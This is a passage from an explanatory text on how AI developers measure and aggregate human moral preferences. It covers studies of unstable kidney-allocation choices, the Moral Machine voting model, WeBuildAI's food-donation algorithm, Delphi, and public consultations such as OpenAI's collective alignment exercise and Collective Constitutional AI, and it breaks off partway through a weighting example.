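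"Normative" has a narrow meaning in this experiment. Participants applied rules that the researchers had written, and nobody asked them whether the rules were good. The experiment therefore doesn't test Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", since both sets of labels are facts about how people answer questions. It shows that a developer can't reliably work out people's verdicts by applying logic to their descriptions. A verdict also seems to depend on how sure someone wants to be before condemning something, which the factual labels don't record.

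Direct verdicts are the right training data if the goal is to reproduce human verdicts. But Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should settle the facts before applying the rule, or reach a verdict and then justify it. Juries usually give a verdict without first reporting their factual findings. A landlord who wanted strict enforcement could prefer the harsher labels, and the experiment wouldn't show that this was a mistake.

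The comparison between groups was not perfectly controlled. The researchers recruited the groups through successive batches of tasks on Amazon's online work marketplace, and blocked people who had worked under one condition from joining another for the same rule. The gap remained when they controlled for age and gender, but they had this information for only some participants.

### Instructions and framing

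Instructions can affect labels even when every annotator answers a factual question. In a 2022 experiment discussed by Balagopalan and colleagues, Paul Röttger and colleagues compared encouraging annotators to apply their own idea of what is hateful with asking them to follow a platform's detailed guidelines. The two sets of instructions led to different labels. Developers need the first approach to learn how much people disagree and the second for consistent enforcement.

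Earlier psychological work found similar effects. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people's willingness to take a gamble depends on whether it is described as a gain or a loss. In a 1970 study by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan, jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they were first asked to estimate the probability that he had committed the act. Question order mattered in that study but not in the pet and meal experiment, so an effect found in one setting may not appear in another.

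### Asking the same person again

The same person can also give different answers to the same question. This matters for systems that learn moral views from a single survey, such as the simulated kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), which used people's judgements to decide which patients should have priority.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, invited participants to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants read about 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details changed to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, each of whom had given at least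 300 answers.

One of the hard cases in the second study offered a choice between these patients:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

About 63 per cent of all answers favoured patient A. On average, people departed from their own more frequent answer 14 per cent of the time in this case, and 14 and 12 per cent of the time in the other two hard cases. In the easy cases, they did so at most 1 per cent of the time. If someone departs from their more frequent answer 14 per cent of the time, two of their answers to the same case, picked at random, will disagree about a quarter of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

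People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one of the hard cases, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. The changes were more common when a model fitted to all the person's answers gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that they came on close calls. Such changes make it harder to learn someone's values, because close calls reveal the most about where one consideration begins to outweigh another.

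Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models based on only 60 answers each would differ somewhat even if the person never changed her mind. To allow for this, they simulated a decision-maker who always followed the same rule and fitted models to the simulated answers in the same way.

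| Models compared | Average agreement, first study | Average agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of the simulated decision-maker | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

A developer who surveyed a typical participant on Monday and again on Thursday would get two models that disagreed on about one pair in five. Roughly half of that disagreement would have occurred even if the participant had been perfectly consistent. The simulated decision-maker is an imperfect benchmark because it checks the patients' features in a fixed order, and a consistent person who weighs all the features together might be harder to model. It is also misleading that people appear to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and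 so contained less random error than the models of single sessions.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar instability in 404 people who completed three to five sessions with similar kidney cases. Depending on the case, they changed their answers about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. The researchers trained a neural network for each person and tested it on answers left out of its training. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and fitted models both varied most than for those who were steady in both.

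Some of that extra error is unavoidable, since no model can predict random variation. But random variation at a constant rate would make a model equally inaccurate in every later session. For the least stable group, models trained on one session became significantly less accurate over time in three of four tests. This suggests these people's preferences were drifting, although growing carelessness could produce the same pattern.

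### Measuring how people value the future

Baum uses the annual discount rate to show how much measurement can matter. A rate of ρ corresponds to a discount factor of 1/(1 + ρ) per year. $1,000 in ten years is worth about $614 today at a rate of 5 per cent, but only about $17 at 50 per cent.

Baum cites a 2002 review of 41 studies that measured these rates from people's behaviour or survey answers. The results ranged from −6 per cent, which means people value a later benefit more than an immediate one, to infinity, which means they don't value the later benefit at all. A self-driving car that used the highest rates would ignore the future harm from its pollution. Some of the variation arose because the studies covered different things, such as money and health, but Baum thinks much of it came from the studies' procedures.

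The range alone cannot show this, because the studies also involved different people. Two experiments provide better evidence. In the first, Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma (1995) asked one group to choose between 100 Dutch florins immediately and 110 in a month, and 82 per cent chose the immediate money. They gave another group the same choice, but with only a 50 per cent chance of receiving the amount chosen, and 39 per cent chose the earlier one. Many people in the first group may therefore have chosen the immediate money more because it was certain than because it came early.

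In the second experiment, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (1993) asked people when they would like to have dinner at a fine French restaurant. Most preferred to go in one month rather than two. Another group chose between having the French dinner in one month and dinner at home in two, or the reverse. Most of this group wanted the French dinner in two months. People in the first group would mostly have eaten at home in the other month anyway, probably, so the two groups faced nearly the same choice. An assistant would therefore book the restaurant for a different month depending on which question it had learned from.

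People's choices can also conflict with what they endorse. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. She may think only that other people should slow down, but Baum notes that people often disagree with their own behaviour on such matters. If she disagrees with hers, a questionnaire about how she ought to drive and a record of how she drives could differ and both be accurate, because they measure different things.

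Baum considers letting designers choose whichever measurement they think gives the better result. He compares this with making organ donation the default, which increases donation while leaving people free to opt out. Designers could let each driver choose how the car measures her values, but they would still influence the result by setting the default. They would also have to decide whether faster or cleaner driving is better, which is the kind of ethical question they had hoped to leave to the public.

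### Which differences are errors

One could reply that some of these differences are errors, which researchers can remove without making a moral judgement. If people choose 100 florins now because they doubt the later payment will arrive, their choice doesn't measure their impatience, and a credible guarantee of payment would help. An unusual answer from a labeller who misread the question isn't evidence of an unusual value. Researchers already use attention checks to exclude careless answers, and they can rewrite confusing questions.

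Repeating questions can also reduce random error. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) recommends sampling people's views on kidney allocation over time, so that the results are more likely to reflect deeply held views than passing judgements. Suppose someone favours patient A, but on any given day has an independent 14 per cent chance of choosing B. Taking the majority of her answers over five days, rather than a single answer, reduces the chance of recording the wrong preference from 14 per cent to about 2 per cent.

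Taking the majority of a person's repeated answers works only if her underlying preference stays the same. If she chooses A on the first three days, then reconsiders and chooses B on the last two, the majority answer is one she has abandoned. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow legitimate changes like this and ignore noise, but that choices alone are often not enough to distinguish the two. Some of their participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have become tired and started to ignore relevant details, in which case the early answers are better evidence of their preferences. Or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case the later answers are better evidence.

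Researchers could help to distinguish these explanations by asking people to explain their answers and by testing whether they consider more features again after a rest, which would suggest tiredness. In the second kidney study, people had to confirm each choice and could go back to change it. They went back less than 2 per cent of the time, so slips that they noticed immediately can explain only a small part of the instability. The remaining answers may still not have been well considered, because a tired person might confirm a careless answer.

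Some instability in people's choices may not be error. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients who need a kidney can choose one patient one day and the other the next without changing her values. Better measurement could identify her indifference, but the hospital would still have to decide which patient gets the kidney.

Removing errors also wouldn't make every pair of measurements agree. A person could understand both versions of the restaurant question and still answer them differently, because one version draws attention to the pleasure of saving the best until last. Someone could likewise accurately describe a dog as large and then sincerely judge that it should be allowed to stay. To choose between such answers, a designer needs to know what the measurement is for. An experiment can show which measurement best predicts a particular kind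 of human judgement, but a designer deciding how a machine should treat people also needs a reason to give that kind of judgement authority.

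## Working systems built on aggregated preferences

Anyone who builds a working system has to decide which of people's judgements it should follow, even without proof that the choice is right. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers made these decisions for self-driving cars, kidney transplants, food donations and everyday conduct. Their papers describe whom they counted, what they measured, how they combined the results and who made most of these choices.

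### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The car might spare its passengers by hitting pedestrians, or spare the pedestrians by hitting a wall. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. These countries and territories fell into three major clusters according to visitors' answers. Visitors volunteered rather than being sampled to represent their countries. MIT News reported that 130 countries supplied at least 100 responses each, so about 100 countries and territories supplied fewer.

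The website's makers wanted to learn how people judge such dilemmas. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used the data to automate the decisions. The data contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 per voter. The researchers described each group of potential victims with 23 numbers: whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs.

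For each voter i, the system learns a list of weights βᵢ, one for each number. The score of an option x is the weighted sum βᵢ · x, and the model links scores to choices by

P(voter i prefers x to z) = Φ(βᵢ · x − βᵢ · z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This works much like the Bradley-Terry model, although a lead of 1 now gives the higher-scoring option an 84 per cent chance of being chosen. The system then averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters. In an emergency, the car would score its options with the average weights and take the one with the highest score, which is quick enough for a split-second decision.

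Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule makes no difference at this last stage. The Borda count, a vote on first choices and many other common rules would all choose the option with the highest score. The theorem doesn't remove the wider problem that different rules choose different options, because it only covers rankings generated by the averaged model. The averaging has already combined the voters' preferences by adding up their scores.

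Suppose two voters slightly favour swerving, each with a score gap of 0.2, and a third strongly favours staying on course, with a gap of 1. The average gap is 0.2 in favour of staying on course, so the car stays on course even though most voters favour swerving. As with other utilities fitted to choices, more consistent voters also get more influence.

Averaging can also give a minority less influence than its size would suggest. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines this danger. Suppose 70 per cent of voters care only about how many people die, 30 per cent care only about who was obeying the law, and all feel equally strongly. When the two considerations conflict, a self-driving car that follows the average sides with the minority only if the legal difference is more than 7/3 times as large as the difference in numbers. If the two differences vary independently and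 follow the same bell curve, the minority prevails in about 26 per cent of conflicts, which is less than its 30 per cent share of voters.

In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count over the individual voters' models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent of the time with ten. The averaging step therefore loses little, but these figures don't measure how well the individual models describe the voters, and 14 answers are few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten features, models picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time when trained on 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 per cent of the time when trained on 100.

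### Whether the popular choice is the right one

An accuracy figure of this kind cannot show that the car would act rightly. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Edmond Awad, one of the survey's authors, described its original purpose as purely descriptive, and questions how anyone could know whether a system's choices are moral. Even if most respondents would sacrifice an old person to save a young one, concluding that a car should do the same requires a further premise.

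Noothigattu and colleagues point out that ethicists have debated moral principles for centuries without agreeing, while a car with failed brakes must do something. They propose the vote as a way to decide in such cases and do not claim that it reveals moral truth. The car would use the vote only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not dictate what to do. Designers could add ethical principles later and keep the vote for cases that the principles leave open.

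They also quote an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that a combination of many people's moral views may be better than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. Whether they cancel out depends on the kind of mistakes people make. If there is a right answer and each of 101 voters independently has a 60 per cent chance of finding it, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a shared prejudice reduces each voter's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. We can't tell from the votes alone which of these situations we are in.

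The argument that a car needs some fallback is stronger. Choosing at random would also be a policy that needed a defence. But this argument supports the vote as a fair procedure, so it matters a great deal who took part and what they could vote on. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong to consider gender or profession when deciding who lives, and that the dilemmas leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. The website's designers chose the features in the dilemmas. A visitor who thought profession should never count could only ignore it in her answers, which would then be averaged with those of people who gave it weight.

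*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) later developed the method further by studying which rules could combine the voters' models, and it lists judicial deliberation among the possible uses. Even with this work, someone still has to choose the features.

### Kidney exchange

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked people to choose the features themselves. Their system is for kidney exchanges, in which patients who have a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets often tie. For example, two patients with blood type B may both be able to swap with the same third patient, so one of them will have to wait. A standard algorithm breaks the tie arbitrarily.

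The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon's online work marketplace. Each person named four attributes that a policy for allocating kidneys "morally ought to take into account" and four that it morally ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and discarded attributes that the American system already used, such as medical compatibility.

| Attribute | Ought to count | Ought not to count | Used in the next step |
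|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 | Yes |
| Health that people seem able to control, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 | Yes |
| General health | 44 | 9 | Yes |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 | No |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 | No |
| Expected future health | 8 | 1 | No |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 | No |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 | No |

Another 289 people then compared imaginary patients who differed only in the top three attributes. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These options give eight different patients, and each participant judged all 28 possible pairs. Participants chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem in 94 per cent of the comparisons that included that patient. They chose the 70-year-old who had five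 drinks a day and had skin cancer in remission in 6.4 per cent of the comparisons that included that patient.

Freedman and colleagues fitted one Bradley-Terry model to all 8,092 answers and used the scores to break ties. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the set of patients with the highest total score among those that reach that number. They considered it inappropriate to give the scores a larger role, because they had not asked anyone whether one preferred patient should come before two others.

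The size of the scores is also hard to interpret. The most popular kind of patient has a score of 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission has 0.236. These scores predict that people will choose the first patient about 81 per cent of the time. They don't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues raise the same objection. Freedman and colleagues tested whether the size of the scores matters by replacing them with evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 0.993, in the same order. The results hardly changed, so they depended almost entirely on the order of the patients.

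In simulations covering five years, the new algorithm and the standard one both matched about 62 per cent of patients. But the new one matched the most popular kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular. The difference mostly affected patients whose blood type, or whose donor's blood type, made them hard to match. Both algorithms usually matched the other patients.

The first survey asked people which considerations should influence a decision. Their answers, which expressed meta-values, determined what the second group could base its choices on. For example, race did not appear in the comparisons because most participants did not find it acceptable. Freedman and colleagues explain that people often have racial and other biases that they reject and would not want a machine to copy. Leaving race out makes the model less likely to learn such a bias, although it could still learn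 subtler ones.

This is good evidence that describing people's higher-order values can partly determine what to count. The researchers didn't need to decide whether race ought to count, because they could ask people. But they made several other decisions that affected the answer. Their stated test for including an attribute was that more people were for counting it than against. The fourth attribute, dependants, passed that test, but they left it out because far fewer people had mentioned it than the third. They used age as an example in the question, which they acknowledge probably raised its total. They also acknowledge that more people might have approved of using criminal records if the survey had asked about them directly.

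Keswani and colleagues, whose participants often changed their answers when they saw the same kidney cases again, described patients by eight features, including dependants, obesity and past violent crimes. A patient's past violent crimes could therefore influence a model built from Keswani's data but not one built from Freedman's.

Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set the weights, but say the best mix is unclear, since medical training doesn't seem to make someone a better judge of whether having small children should matter. Their single set of scores also hides disagreement among participants, a problem that *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses.

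### Food donation

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, often for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project in which researchers helped staff, donors, recipient organisations and volunteers, who knew these decisions first-hand, design an algorithm to recommend recipients.

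Earlier interviews had shown which factors these groups considered important. The researchers selected the ones that came up most often and for which they had reliable data, including travel time, poverty in the area and the date of an organisation's last donation. They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have led participants to make biased guesses about the clients' race, gender or age.

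Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, and a program learned a model of that person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, giving points to each factor. The 15 people who completed the study saw both models, along with the cases where the two gave different results, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

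For some people, the two methods produced different values. One member of staff thought about day-to-day problems such as travel time when she compared organisations, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule. She kept the model learned from her comparisons because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry chose his written rule, although it predicted only 76 per cent of his answers on new pairs and his learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

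These two participants used their meta-values to settle the question raised by Baum's fast-driving environmentalist, whose behaviour and questionnaire answers disagree. The researchers chose which two methods to offer, but each participant could inspect the results and reject one, so the researchers didn't have to decide whether principles or individual judgements are better evidence of what someone values.

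For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients and a Borda count combines the rankings. Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more influence than others, so the researchers averaged the shares they suggested and divided each group's share equally among its members. Procaccia's lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026) still uses the system as its main example and gives the size of each group.

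| Group | Participants | Share of the vote | Share per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of 412 Food Rescue | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

One member of staff therefore counts about as much as five recipient organisations. Participants said the staff deserved more weight because they knew the whole operation, and 13 of the 15 who gave their views ranked the staff first. Most donors gave their own group the lowest weight or tied it for lowest, because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. This is some evidence that people don't simply vote to increase their own influence, at least when they have little at stake.

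The charity's staff recruited participants by emailing their contact list, and the researchers accepted volunteers roughly in the order they replied, while trying to include different kinds of organisation. All but one of the participants were white. The clients, who ate the food, had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually didn't know how the food reached them, that the charity had no contact details for them, and that the staff of recipient organisations could represent their interests. These are reasonable practical grounds, and the researchers planned to include clients later. Still, the average that gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the vote came from people reached through the staff's contacts, and clients might have suggested other weights.

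*WeBuildAI* reports that, in a test on 1,760 past donations, the algorithm spread the food more evenly than the staff had. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20 per cent of donations under the algorithm and about 5 per cent under the staff. The algorithm also sent more food to poor areas. The median poverty rate in the areas served was 21.6 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent under the staff, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. These results come from replaying past data rather than from a trial. In the finished design, a member of staff makes the final decision from a list of 12 recommendations, so real results would also depend on the staff's choices.

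Participants generally considered the algorithm fair because so many groups had helped build it. One volunteer agreed that it was fair, but trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. She also doubted whether everyone had thought about their answers as carefully as she had.

*What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice, and it calls for more expressive forms of democratic participation. In Pittsburgh, participants could say which of two pantries should get a carload of bread, but the comparisons gave them no way to say that the city should rely less on donated bread.

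More recent work has given participants a larger role in designing the voting rule. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a budget in which 38 residents evaluated 121 proposals and used a rule developed with participants to distribute 378,901 Swiss francs among 43 of them. The residents could judge each proposal themselves, which no group could do for every donation a busy food charity receives.

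### Delphi

Delphi, a language model that gives moral judgements on everyday situations, covered a far wider range of questions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) trained it on 1.7 million judgements by crowd workers. Its answers could change with context. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, even to please a child, but labelled killing a bear to save a child as acceptable.

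Researchers chose the datasets and merged them into one collection. Unlike the food system, Delphi has no separate model for each person, so it gives no individual a vote. Training combines everyone's labels, much as RLHF combines annotators' comparisons. On new examples from the same collection, Delphi's judgements matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model of the time.

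Jiang and colleagues called this descriptive ethics, because Delphi learns to predict what people judge right or wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response by Zeerak Talat and colleagues, rejects that description and calls Delphi "an inconsistent model of normative ethics". On this view, Delphi's outputs work as verdicts. A user who asks about killing a bear sees the answer "It's wrong", with no mention of the people who supplied the judgement.

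In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues still describe Delphi as a predictor of people's judgements, and acknowledge that it is biased and inconsistent. They compare it to half of a method proposed by Rawls, in which a researcher collects many people's moral opinions and looks for patterns in them, but also uses principles of justice to reject some widely held beliefs. Delphi does only the collecting, so they call it a first step that still needs top-down principles.

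Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different parts of the system. The training is descriptive, since each label records what a crowd worker thought. But the output is phrased as a moral claim, such as "It's wrong", which could be false even if every annotator agreed with it. An output that only described the annotators' views would be something like "About 80 per cent of annotators would call this wrong".

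The distinction also affects what counts as a fault. Inconsistent answers are a serious problem in a set of moral verdicts, but could be accurate in a description of people who disagree with one another or contradict themselves. Likewise, if many people hold a prejudice, an accurate description should report it. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and tried to protect it from social biases. To treat the crowd's prejudices as faults, they needed a standard other than the crowd's first answers. People's own rejection of prejudice could supply one, as it did for race in the kidney survey, but the Declaration states what people are owed.

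Delphi's public website received more than four million queries. Other researchers used Delphi to guide AI agents in text-based stories towards socially acceptable behaviour and to help detect unsafe dialogue. In these uses, Delphi's predictions help decide what a machine does, so they are no longer only descriptive.

### How far the cases can be generalised

Ordinary people can do more than supply raw preferences to these systems. In the kidney study they helped choose the relevant facts, and in Pittsburgh they chose between two models of their own values and proposed how to divide the votes. Designers therefore don't have to make all such choices alone.

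Researchers still made important choices in all four systems, especially about whom to ask, but four examples can't prove that such choices are unavoidable. Freedman's team could have run another survey on how many attributes to keep, and Lee's team could have asked a wider public whether clients should vote. Past systems can't show whether someone would always have to choose the participants for such surveys, because that depends on the logic of the method.

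The cases also provide little evidence about how much the researchers' choices mattered, because nobody repeated the whole process with different people. A second team could repeat the kidney survey without mentioning age, or rebuild the food algorithm with clients among the voters, and compare the new recommendations with the originals. If the recommendations were nearly always the same, the choice of participants would matter little in practice. If the two food algorithms often sent food to different places, the charity would have to decide which group of voters to follow.

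## Surveys and public consultations that aim at the values of a nation or of humanity

A food charity can invite most of the groups it works with to help design its algorithm, but a chatbot developer with users worldwide has to rely on a sample of them. The developer must decide how to choose the sample, how much weight to give each answer, and what to do when the answers conflict with its own policy.

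### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compares it with the views of about 1,000 people. The comparison followed pilot studies of a similar size, which OpenAI mentioned in February 2025.

The participants lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. They had to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. OpenAI does not describe any weighting by population, so Americans' share of the answers was roughly eight times their share of the world's population.

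Participants, who didn't read the Model Spec, each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, with four possible responses to each prompt. OpenAI generated three of the responses to represent different opinions about the best answer, and its model GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the responses, gave their reasons, scored a list of criteria for a good response and wrote criteria of their own.

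OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the text of the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure depends partly on the ranker. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the text. If its interpretations followed popular opinion, its rankings would match the public's more often than the text alone justifies.

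OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into new wording, neither of which used a voting rule. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed amendments, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted amendments, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher's method would be hard to extend to many more people.

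In an internal review, staff then weighed the drafts against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey couldn't measure. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### One disputed rule, from answers to final wording

Some prompts tested a rule against helping manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the exercise, many participants wanted the model to produce more political content tailored to its audience. OpenAI rejected this because it risked large-scale political targeting of individuals.

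It did adopt a clarification. According to OwnYourAI, the old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of the topic, politician or party.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) contains this wording and illustrates it with examples. The model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but it should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In a harder example, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but not arguments tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending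 to be the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* separately prohibits individualised campaign messages, even if a human reviews them before sending.

The public's answers therefore helped to clarify something OpenAI already allowed, but OpenAI did not make the larger change that many participants wanted. Its reason for refusing is plausible. Participants judged one response at a time, and someone who thinks a single tailored letter is harmless may still object to a campaign that sends ten million of them. However, the survey doesn't show that participants would have changed their minds, because OpenAI didn't ask about mass campaigns. It could have described the risk in a follow-up question and asked whether they still wanted the change.

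LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports a similar outcome on erotica for consenting adults. Participants supported it, but OpenAI postponed any change until it had done more research and product work.

### Asking people for their criteria

A ranking doesn't show why someone prefers a response. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) published the criteria that the same participants had rated and written. For each prompt, people rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. After the researchers removed unclear and irrelevant entries, about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained.

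They score a new response by adding up the contributions of the criteria it meets, then dividing by the highest score a response could achieve. Each criterion contributes

average rating × n^(1/4)

where n is the number of people who rated it. Suppose one participant writes a criterion and rates it 8, while 16 people give another an average of 5. The contributions are 8 and 10, so the second counts for more. If the researchers had used the average alone, the first would count for more, by 8 to 5. If they had added up everyone's ratings, the second would count ten times as much, by 80 to 8. Averaging also hides conflict, since a criterion that half the raters give 10 and half give −10 contributes nothing, just like one that nobody cares about.

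A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict with one another. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several wives, in rural Senegal. On the full list, leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and including relevant Islamic context both have positive ratings. The short list contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

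In a test of the scores, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts, including 297 people from 31 countries who had not taken part before. When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the order of the crowd's average ranking for about 75 per cent of pairs. The higher second figure is unsurprising, because people disagree with one another and no single score can match them all.

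The criteria make it possible to test a disputed value directly. For example, one prompt comes from a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The short list for this prompt rewards a response that encourages the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't promote this can remove the criterion and see whether another model then scores best. Hitzig and colleagues say there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences, and suggest reporting results under several weightings or for separate groups.

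### Consultations by other organisations

Other projects have tried to reach more countries or more people. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses in live conversations with 21 language models. It includes samples chosen to represent the British and American populations. Because PRISM links each rating to the person who gave it, researchers can reweight the ratings or compare groups, which is impossible with anonymous comparisons. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs Global Dialogues, a recurring survey that asks people in dozens of countries about their hopes and fears for AI and how they want it to behave.

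In 2025 Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of current language models. This is a problem for surveys that ask people to choose between a model's usual answers. If all four responses to a question about family duties are individualist, someone who puts the family first can only choose the least bad one, and she will appear in the data to accept individualism. OpenAI's method of generating responses from different points of view reduces this problem, although a model still generates the points of view.

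In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. They sought a sample that represented the country by age, gender, income and geography. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The software also identifies groups of people who vote alike.

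The organisers favoured statements with support in every group. Their measure, group-aware consensus, multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. In an invented example, one group has 800 people and another has 200. If 90 per cent of the large group and 30 per cent of the small one accept a statement, it has 78 per cent support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement that 70 per cent of each group accept has 70 per cent support overall but scores 0.49, so it ranks higher. The rule makes it hard for a large group to impose its views, but it also excludes questions that divide the groups, even if a chatbot will have to answer them.

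Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own responses during training. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic's staff had written. Anthropic later added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

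People agree more easily on general statements than on specific cases. Nearly everyone could accept that a chatbot should be honest and kind, yet they might disagree about what it should tell a dying patient. Having people rank responses reveals such disagreements, but someone then has to infer a general rule from the rankings, a step OpenAI describes as "not an exact science".

### How weighting changes the majority

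Even a perfectly accurate survey can produce different majorities, depending on whether each person, each country or each user counts equally. In an invented example, five countries consider whether a chatbot should write political messages tailored to individual voters. It could refuse, write them with a label saying an AI wrote them, or write them freely. In each country, 90 per cent of people prefer one answer and 5 per cent prefer each of the others, and the chatbot's users are split in the same way.

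| Country | Population | Users | Answer that 90% prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large country | 60 million | 2.8 million | Refuse |
| One country with many users | 10 million | 6 million | Write freely |
| Three small countries, each | 10 million | 0.4 million | Write with a label |

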